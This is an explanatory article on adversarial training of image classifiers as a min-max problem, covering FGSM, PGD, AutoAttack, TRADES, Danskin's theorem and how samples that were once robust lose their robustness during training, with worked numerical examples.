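# Adversarial training as a min-max problem, and the forgetting of samples it had made robust

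## Adversarial examples, attacks and robust accuracy

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. During training, an attack makes the small change to each input that most damages the model's prediction, and the model then learns to classify the altered input correctly. Researchers usually write this as the min-max problem of finding the parameters that minimise the loss under the worst small change to each input. In practice, each round of training attacks only the current model, and inputs that withstood attack earlier can become vulnerable again. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

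### Classifiers, loss and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "ship". Almost all current image classifiers are neural networks. A network's output depends on its parameters, which are millions of adjustable numbers written together as θ. A sample is one input x with its correct label y.

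The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network is on a sample. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is near one and very large when the probability is near zero. To lower the average loss, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters on a small batch of samples. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the program moves the parameters a short step the opposite way. An epoch is one pass through all the training samples, and runs of 100 or 200 epochs are common.

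A trained classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one or more for each class. The surface between regions is the decision boundary. The margin of a correctly classified sample is its distance from that boundary, or the size of the smallest change that would make the classifier mislabel it. Every parameter update moves the boundary and so changes margins, including those of samples outside the current batch.

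### Adversarial examples and the perturbation ball

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network with high accuracy on photographs can misclassify images almost identical to them. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a wrong class, and for every sample in every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise more than fifteen times as large left about half the digits correctly classified. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images.

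Small changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n input values by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The sum then grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight, so the effect increases with the number of values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. If they range from 0 to 1, shifting each by 0.03 raises the sum by more than 90m. Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel out. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness.

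An adversarial example is an input changed within a small, fixed limit to make a model err. This limit is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it is meaningful only with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm counts how many values changed.

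For small colour images, the most common setting is an L∞ budget of 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8. A red value of 120, for example, can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each independently of the others. The images within reach make up the original image's perturbation ball, which is box-shaped under the L∞ norm.

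A sample is robust if the model classifies it correctly throughout its perturbation ball, or equivalently, if its margin in the same norm is larger than the budget. Nobody can check this by trying every image in the ball. A small photograph has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 whole-number settings, so the number of images in its ball can have more than 3,700 digits.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

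Attacks therefore search the ball for points where the loss is high. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the parameters, and so learn which way to push each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For each value, FGSM works out whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss, then moves the value by the whole budget in that direction. This gives the worst point in the ball for a linear model with two classes. It only approximates that point for a deep network, because the loss can curve within the ball and a single long step may miss it.

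Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the perturbation ball, the attack moves the image back to the nearest point inside it, which is the "projection" in the name. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents FGSM as a one-step scheme for finding the worst perturbation and PGD as its more powerful multi-step form. A typical version for training starts from a random point in the ball and takes ten steps of 2/255, which add up to 20/255, enough to cross the ball. The number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten.

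AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that researchers use as a common test. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) lists them as two variants of PGD, called APGD, together with targeted FAB and Square. The APGD variants adjust their step size automatically and differ in the loss they try to raise. FAB looks for the closest point across the decision boundary. Square changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs only the network's output scores, not its gradients. A sample passes the test only if all four attacks fail.

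AutoAttack is slow. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) gives running times of about 115 and 177 hours for two leading CIFAR-10 models on a single V100 graphics processor. Researchers commonly use PGD-10 to track a model's robustness from epoch to epoch and run AutoAttack only on the version they finally choose.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of samples that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it can depend heavily on which attack is used. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 51.31% under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack for the same training method at the same budget.

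Robust accuracy measured with an attack can overestimate the true value but not underestimate it. Finding a misclassified image in the ball proves that the network is not robust on that sample, but an attack can fail to find one that exists. An early case was defensive distillation, a training method on which existing attacks failed to find adversarial examples; *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) used new attacks and found that the method was of limited value. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score. For one network with an unusual activation function, more persistent attacks lowered the figure from 18.50% to 7.40%.

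For some networks, a mathematical proof can cover every point in the ball, but these networks lose a lot of accuracy. One such model on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. In nearly all other work, a "robust sample" is one for which a stated attack found no error.

Four datasets recur in this research:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
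- CIFAR-100 has the same image size and the same numbers of images, but 100 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, also at 32 by 32 pixels and in ten classes.
- TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.

Robust accuracy drops quickly as the number of classes grows. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for 98 models on CIFAR-10 and 32.12% for 38 models on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255. Results on one dataset are therefore of little use for judging what counts as good on another.

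### How training on adversarial examples began

Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples, also tried training on them. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the original training set of handwritten digits. A small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for one of the same size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. The gain appeared only when they also made adversarial examples for the network's inner layers. Their search procedure was too slow for wider use.

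FGSM removed that obstacle because it needs only one extra gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples, continually regenerating those examples against the current model. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86% or above, so adding variety to the images was not enough.

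Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) report in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained on one-step attacks such as FGSM remained vulnerable to multi-step ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* replaced FGSM with PGD, and Bai and colleagues describe the result as the standard way to do adversarial training. The paper's CIFAR-10 model has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, compared with 94.78% and 0.0% for a network without adversarial training.

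### The best results on CIFAR-10

The top-ranked network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 8/255, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was trained on 300 million synthetic images and has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The network classifies about 20 of every 100 test images correctly when they are unaltered but incorrectly after an attacker changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps in 255.

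Some reported figures are higher. Bunzel calls a different model the most robust because it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but stronger attacks have since reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. In 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 95.76% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but the leaderboard does not list their model.

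Two defences from late 2026 go further by adding randomness to the network's predictions. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reached 76.63% robust accuracy under a version of AutoAttack adapted to random models, and Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, reached 76.11%. RobustBench does not rank randomised models, on the ground that such defences often make gradients harder to use without making the classifier much more robust. Habibi and colleagues treat leaderboard scores as context rather than a direct comparison. When Ye and colleagues switched off the noise after training, robust accuracy fell to 37.38%, below the 46.99% of the adversarially trained network they had started from. Their gain therefore depends on the noise, not on wider margins in the underlying network.

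Bartoldson and colleagues also projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much data and computing power go into training. In a small study, people also reached only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer fitted its original label. The best-ranked model is still about 16 percentage points below that ceiling, and closing the gap with current methods is projected to take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, far more than is feasible.

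### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a network's loss of earlier learning when it trains on new data or tasks. The idea comes from research in the late 1980s on learning tasks in sequence, in which small networks lost one set of arithmetic facts while learning another. For example, if a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on telling cars from lorries, both tasks use the same parameters, but the new updates follow only the loss on vehicles. Nothing keeps the parameters at values that also worked for animals, so accuracy on the old task can collapse quickly. Ordinary training on a single dataset largely avoids this because every epoch returns to every sample. Adversarial training also returns to every image, but it computes a new perturbation each time against the current parameters, so perturbations from earlier epochs drop out of the training data.

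## The min-max problem and how it is solved in practice

For n training samples, adversarial training tries to solve this problem:

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ max { L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

In this formula, xᵢ is the i-th training image, yᵢ is its correct label, and δᵢ is a perturbation, a list of numbers that the attacker adds to the pixel values. The condition ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε keeps the altered image inside the perturbation ball. L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) is the network's loss on the altered image, measured against the original label. The inner maximisation, "max", finds the highest loss anywhere in the ball. The sum divided by n averages these worst losses over the training set, though one could instead minimise the largest of them. The outer minimisation, min_θ, is over the network's parameters and makes the average as low as possible. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker chooses each perturbation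 after seeing the parameters.

A sample is robust if the highest cross-entropy loss in the ball is below ln 2, about 0.69. The network then gives the correct label a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no other label can be more probable. A robust sample can also have a higher worst-case loss, because with ten classes a network can be right while giving the correct label a probability of only 0.3, which is a loss of 1.2.

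### From robust optimisation to neural networks

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues trace min-max formulas to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimisation applies the same idea to planning problems with uncertain data. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) give the example of a linear programme, which finds quantities x that minimise a cost c·x under the constraints Ax ≤ b. If the numbers in A, b and c are measured imprecisely, a small error can make the best plan very costly or even impossible to carry out. The robust version defines an "uncertainty set" of values that the data might take and selects the plan whose worst-case cost is lowest. Shaham and colleagues treated the neighbourhood of each training image as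 its uncertainty set, which gives the min-max formula above.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already described a min-max problem in 2014, mainly for logistic regression, a linear classifier. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) stated it for neural networks in general, with a choice of loss functions and norms. Both 2015 papers made the inner maximisation much easier by approximating the network with a linear function around each image. They computed the worst perturbation for that function in one step and trained on the perturbed image. The method of Shaham and colleagues needs two forward-backward passes through the network per update, one to find the perturbations and one to change the parameters, so they expected training to take twice as long as usual.

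One-step attacks were also too weak as a test. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can then tell apart. The FGSM attack in that test had missed the damaging perturbations.

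The contribution of Mądry and colleagues was to take the inner maximisation seriously and spend many steps on it. Their CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of 8/255, show the difference this makes for one large network:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

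The network trained on FGSM examples is more accurate on FGSM examples than on unaltered images, and fails completely under PGD. It has learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. The outer minimisation worked, but it minimised the loss on FGSM examples instead of the worst-case loss.

### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. For example, a classifier with weights (2, −1) multiplies each input value by its weight, adds the products to get a score, and predicts +1 if the score is positive. For the input (0.3, 0.2), whose correct label is +1, the score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the prediction is correct.

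Suppose an attacker may change each value by up to 0.1. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first value, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative one. The input becomes (0.2, 0.3) and the score falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so the prediction is still correct. If the limit is 0.15 instead, the input becomes (0.15, 0.35), the score is −0.05, and the prediction is wrong.

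Changing an input value with weight wⱼ by at most ε can lower the score by at most ε|wⱼ|, so the largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 3ε in the example. Goodfellow and colleagues write the same quantity as ε·m·n. The score can reach zero when ε is 0.4/3, about 0.133, which is the margin of this input in the L∞ norm.

Other norms change the multiplier. Huang and colleagues express it as the "dual norm", the largest change in the score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. For an L2 limit, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, here √5, or about 2.24. For a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest absolute weight, here 2, because the attacker does best by putting the whole change into one input value.

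Once the worst case is known exactly, training becomes an ordinary minimisation. A sample labelled +1 with score s has logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−s)), and adversarial training uses the worst score instead of the clean one. The table shows one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 on either the clean input (0.3, 0.2) or the perturbed input (0.2, 0.3).

| | Weights | Sum of absolute weights | Clean score | Worst score at budget 0.1 |
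|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (2, −1) | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After a clean step | (2.12, −0.92) | 3.04 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| After an adversarial step | (2.10, −0.86) | 2.95 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Both steps raise the clean score. The clean step also increases the sum of absolute weights, which lets an attacker do more damage, while the adversarial step reduces that sum. This reflects a wider link between robustness and penalties on large weights. Shaham and colleagues cite a proof that least-squares regression with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights has the same solution as a robust regression problem without the penalty.

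The linear case is easier than that of a deep network because the worst perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights and on the label. It is therefore the same for every input of a class and changes only when a weight changes sign. In a deep network, the worst perturbation differs from image to image and can change with every update.

### The PGD update and the training loop

For a deep network no formula gives the worst perturbation, so the attack has to search for it. One step of PGD with an L∞ budget is

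xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the altered image after t steps and α is the step size. The sign works as in FGSM, with α in place of the whole budget. The projection Π cuts off each value at its limit. If a red value was originally 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, a step up from 127 leads to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. Implementations also keep every value within the valid range from 0 to 255.

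The full training procedure puts this search inside ordinary gradient descent:

1. Set the parameters θ to random starting values.
2. Draw a batch of training samples, for example 128 images with their labels.
3. Pick a random starting point in the perturbation ball of each image.
4. Hold θ fixed and run K steps of PGD on every image in the batch.
5. Compute the average loss on the final altered images, with the original labels, and its gradient with respect to θ. Treat the perturbations as constants in this calculation.
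6. Move θ a short step against that gradient.
7. Discard the perturbations and return to step 2 with the next batch, until the planned number of epochs is complete.

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the parameter update needs one more of each. Training with PGD-10 therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They ran the attack from only one starting point per image because the image would get a new one in the next epoch.

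With batches of 128, CIFAR-10 training makes 391 updates between one visit to an image and the next, and the loop never checks whether the perturbation from the last visit has become harmful again. This check would be unnecessary if step 4 found the true maximum over the ball, which contains all earlier perturbations. But PGD follows a single path through the ball, so it can miss an earlier perturbation that has become harmful again.

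The worst-case loss a network can reach also depends on its size. A boundary that separates the whole balls around the images has to be more complicated than one that separates only the images themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every input, although networks of the same size became accurate with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised the clean accuracy of PGD-trained networks from 79.4% to 87.3%, and their robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.7% to 45.8%.

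### TRADES

The main variant of this procedure is TRADES. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives it by splitting the robust error into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of samples that the model misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attack within the budget can push across the decision boundary. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a natural error of about 6% and a boundary error of about 20%.

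TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max { KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another and is zero when they are identical. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the penalty in this form and notes that in practice the perturbation comes from a few projected gradient steps on the KL term. In the training loop above, step 4 would then raise the divergence instead of the loss, and step 5 would use both terms.

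Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. Standard adversarial training uses only the attacked image, where the loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. In TRADES, the clean loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and the divergence between the clean and attacked outputs is 0.31. With β = 6, the total loss is 0.11 + 6 × 0.31 = 1.97, and almost all of it comes from the divergence. A larger β gives more weight to stable predictions and less to clean accuracy.

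The penalty does not use the correct label. If the network confidently gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball, the penalty is close to zero, and only the clean loss pushes the network to correct it. Standard adversarial training has no clean term and computes its loss at the attacked point using the correct label.

Objectives of this form existed before TRADES. In 2015 Huang and colleagues described a method by Miyato and others as the clean loss plus the divergence between clean and perturbed outputs. With TRADES, Zhang and colleagues added a theory to justify minimizing this sum. They showed that it is a differentiable upper bound on the robust error and proved that no tighter bound of its kind holds for all data distributions and classifiers.

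Comparisons between TRADES and standard adversarial training need matched settings, because differences in weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the attack's random start and the handling of batch normalisation can together shift robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 percentage points. Researchers are still studying the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that changing the perturbation strength for training samples near the decision boundary barely affected robustness, so the original formula's single ε for all samples may be stricter than necessary.

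### Danskin's theorem

Step 5 of the training loop treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s justifies this.

Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one sample under perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be the highest value of g over the ball. A small change in θ can affect φ both by changing the loss at the current worst perturbation and by moving the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem implies that if the worst perturbation is unique, its movement does not affect the gradient of φ, which equals the gradient of g with respect to θ at that perturbation.

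A function of two numbers shows why. Let g(θ, δ) = 2θδ − δ², with δ between −10 and 10. For θ = 3, the maximum is at δ = 3, and φ = 9. If θ rises to 3.1, the maximum moves to δ = 3.1 and φ becomes 9.61. Keeping δ = 3 gives 9.60. The error is only 0.01 because g is flat in δ near its maximum, and the error shrinks with the square of the change in θ. At θ = δ = 3, the derivative of g with respect to θ is 2δ = 6, which is also the derivative of φ.

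This saves a great deal of computation because the training program does not have to differentiate through the steps of the attack. Any attack that finds the maximum will work.

### When perturbations tie

The theorem guarantees less when several perturbations share the highest loss. Suppose perturbations A and B of one sample do, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two parameters are (1, 2) for A and (1, −2) for B. PGD returns only one of them, say A, and the update moves the parameters against its gradient, along (−1, −2). The loss under A changes at a rate of (1, 2)·(−1, −2) = −5, but the loss under B changes at a rate of (1, −2)·(−1, −2) = 3. The worst-case loss is the higher of the two, so it rises at rate 3. A step along (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses at rate 1.

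A smaller learning rate does not help. If both losses start at 1 and change linearly, a step of 0.01 times the gradient raises B's loss to 1.03, and a step of 0.001 times the gradient still raises it to 1.003.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this contradicts a corollary in the paper by Mądry and colleagues. The corollary states that the negative gradient at any worst perturbation is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. The proof correctly shows that a step along the positive gradient raises the worst-case loss, but the inference that a step in the opposite direction must lower it is valid only for a smooth function, and the maximum of several functions can have a kink. In the example, a step along (1, 2) raises the loss under A at rate 5, and a step along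 (−1, −2) raises the loss under B at rate 3, so the worst-case loss rises in both directions.

Volkan Cevher, a co-author, uses a still simpler case in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is the product of one parameter θ and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every perturbation gives the same loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a descent step moves θ below 0, away from its best value.

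Latorre and colleagues fix this by using several worst perturbations at once, in a method they call Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). The method collects M adversarial examples, computes the gradient for each, finds the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length, and steps in the opposite direction, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes. For A and B, the weighted averages run from (1, 2) to (1, −2), and the shortest is (1, 0), so the step goes along (−1, 0). If the shortest average is zero, as in Cevher's case, no direction lowers all the tied losses at once. For losses that are convex in the parameters, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) quotes a version of Danskin's theorem in which the set of all weighted averages of the gradients takes the place of the gradient.

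Exact ties should be rare. In 2015 Huang and colleagues proved that the gradient at the worst perturbation is correct "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except on a set of parameter values with zero volume. Near-ties can still be a problem, because real updates have a finite size. If the loss is 1.00 under A and 0.99 under B, the gradient at A is technically the right one, but following it lowers the worst-case loss only if the step is shorter than 0.0033 times the gradient. A step of 0.01 times the gradient raises the worst-case loss to 1.02.

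Near-ties seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. The perturbations lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, at angles close to 90 degrees. Cevher also reports clearly separate perturbations whose losses cluster around a value far above the clean loss. Training itself may also produce near-ties, since each update lowers the highest loss found and so brings it closer to the next highest.

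The practical gain from the correction was limited. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable, on networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the statistics of each batch. Most image classifiers use batch normalisation together with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and is not smooth at zero. On such networks standard PGD training still performed better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. DDi also has to find several adversarial examples where the standard loop needs one.

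Raina and colleagues tested DDi on text classifiers and found that most of its apparent gain in robustness came from overconfidence. On a dataset of film reviews, DDi raised accuracy under a word-replacement attack from 17.8% to 56.5%. But DDi scales every gradient to the same length, which made the classifier almost 100% confident in nearly all its predictions and left the attack with hardly any signal to follow. Ordinary training with the same gradient scaling reached 47.2%. Scaling up the outputs of the undefended classifier, which makes it more confident without changing any prediction, gave 54.4%. The gains largely disappeared once Raina and colleagues corrected the confidence levels. Their experiment does not overturn the results on images, which used different data and attacks, but it shows that a better direction in theory can come with a side effect that makes the attack an unreliable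 test of robustness.

### Approximate attacks and non-convex losses

Even without ties, Danskin's theorem requires the true maximum, and PGD only approximates it. The loss of a deep network is not concave in the input, so it can have many separate peaks inside one ball, and PGD climbs the nearest one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason, although adversarial training works well in practice against the kind of perturbation used in training.

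If an attack finds a poor maximum, the resulting update can be useless. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update direction may even be zero, so that training stops making progress. For the loss θδ again, now with δ between 0 and 1 and θ = 1, the true maximum is at δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. If the attack stops at δ = 0, the gradient is 0 and θ does not change. An attack on a real image can fail similarly by ending at a point that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. The loss there is almost flat, and the sample contributes almost nothing to the update.

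Mądry and colleagues answer with a weaker guarantee. The peak that PGD found is the highest point in some smaller region around it. Danskin's theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region, so, ties aside, a small enough update makes progress against such an attacker. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it gives up the main attraction of the min-max formula, which was that it covered the whole ball. The guarantee does not extend to the other peaks, including those that earlier epochs had already lowered.

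They argue that this matters little because the losses from 100,000 starting points were tightly clustered. If all the peaks that PGD can reach are about equally high, any of them gives a fair estimate of the worst-case loss. They acknowledge that a much higher, isolated peak could exist, but argue that other gradient-based attacks would struggle to find it too. In their own tests, accuracy was moderately lower under a thorough search than under a quick one. On MNIST, it fell from 93.2% under a 40-step attack with one start to 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 starts. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 50.0% with seven steps, the number used in training, to 45.8% with twenty. Two peaks with the same loss can also have very different gradients, as A and B did, and lowering one need not lower the other.

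The choice of loss adds a further approximation. The aim is to prevent errors, but an error count has no useful gradient, so both the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation use cross-entropy. This is sound for the outer minimisation, because pushing cross-entropy low enough forces the number of errors down. Cevher argues that it is not sound for the attacker, since a higher cross-entropy need not mean an error. Suppose one point in the ball gives three classes the probabilities 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, where the first class is correct, and another gives 0.48, 0.51 and 0.01. Cross-entropy is higher at the first point (0.80 against 0.73), so an attack that maximises it would choose that point, even though only the second is misclassified. Cevher and colleagues instead run a separate search for each wrong class to find the point where that class leads the correct one by the most, and train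 on the point with the largest lead. On CIFAR-10, this takes nine searches per image instead of one.

The outer minimisation has no firm guarantee either. The loss is not convex in the parameters, so gradient descent may settle at a point that is far from the best, and a step in a descent direction is certain to reduce the loss only if it is small enough. Adversarial training also makes the steps less reliable. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues) reports larger and more variable gradients than in ordinary training, and the usual optimiser converges more slowly when the variation is high.

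Mądry and colleagues showed that the average loss on newly generated adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that the loop reduces that average. However, the measurement uses fresh perturbations in each epoch, and the loss on individual samples can rise even as the average falls.

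## What the worst case covers and what it leaves out

The min-max formula takes the worst case only over perturbations. It finds the highest loss in the perturbation ball for each training image, then averages these losses, so a low loss on one image can offset a high loss on another. Each loss is computed with the current parameters, so the formula doesn't take into account the parameters of an earlier epoch or which samples were robust then.

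Suppose a two-class classifier trains on four samples, and one update changes their worst-case losses as shown below. With two classes, a sample is robust exactly when its worst-case loss is below ln 2, about 0.69.

| Sample | Worst-case loss before | Worst-case loss after | Robust before | Robust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | yes | no |
| B | 2.00 | 1.20 | no | no |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | yes | yes |
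| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.70 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The average falls, so by the formula this update is an improvement. But A is now a lost sample, and robust accuracy has dropped from 75% to 50%. Minimising the largest loss instead of the average would not have helped, because the largest loss also fell, from 2.00 to 1.20. A count of errors would have shown the damage here, but if B had become robust in the same update, the count would not have changed. Detecting that A was lost requires a record of earlier results, which the formula does not contain.

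### When no memory would be needed

Forgetting would be impossible if the worst-case loss stayed below ln 2 on every training sample. Suppose the attack at epoch 20 found a perturbation δ₂₀ for an image x. The perturbation ball depends on x, the norm and ε, none of which changes during training, so δ₂₀ is still in the ball at epoch 100. Therefore

L(θ₁₀₀, x + δ₂₀, y) ≤ max { L(θ₁₀₀, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } < ln 2

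and the network at epoch 100 classifies the saved adversarial example correctly. The same is true of perturbations from every other epoch, including those that no attack ever found. This is the guarantee that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* derives from the formula.

A small average worst-case loss does not guarantee that every sample is robust. Losses are never negative, so the share of samples with a worst-case loss of ln 2 or more is at most the average divided by ln 2. An average of 0.07 still allows about 10% of the samples to be non-robust. To guarantee that all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are robust, the average would have to be below 0.000014. The guarantee also requires the true maximum loss in each ball, which PGD can miss, and it covers only the balls around training images, not those around test images.

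Networks that meet the condition exist in theory. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves by construction that sufficiently large networks can achieve arbitrarily small adversarial training error. Some of these networks also do well on new data, under conditions on data quality, class separation and perturbation size. The proof does not show that gradient descent finds these networks.

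### How far training stays from the ideal

In ordinary training, large networks can fit every training image. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that under PGD-10 attacks, the same kinds of network can hardly reach zero error on the training images within 100 epochs. Much larger networks reduced this error only by a small factor, and slightly larger perturbation budgets raised it considerably. With a budget of 16/255, ResNet-18, a standard network, hardly reached zero error even on the unaltered training images. Even larger networks or longer training can bring the adversarial training error close to zero, but forgetting can still occur before the error gets that low.

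Accuracy on test data is much lower. Rice, Wong and Kolter tracked robust accuracy during training on several datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). The table gives the highest robust accuracy and the average over the last five epochs, under PGD with an L∞ budget. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust test accuracy | Final robust test accuracy |
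|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The loss on attacked training images kept falling while these test results got worse, a pattern called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the drop of 8.2 percentage points means that at least about 820 of the 10,000 test images withstood the attack at the best epoch but not at the end. The true number is higher if other images became robust in the meantime.

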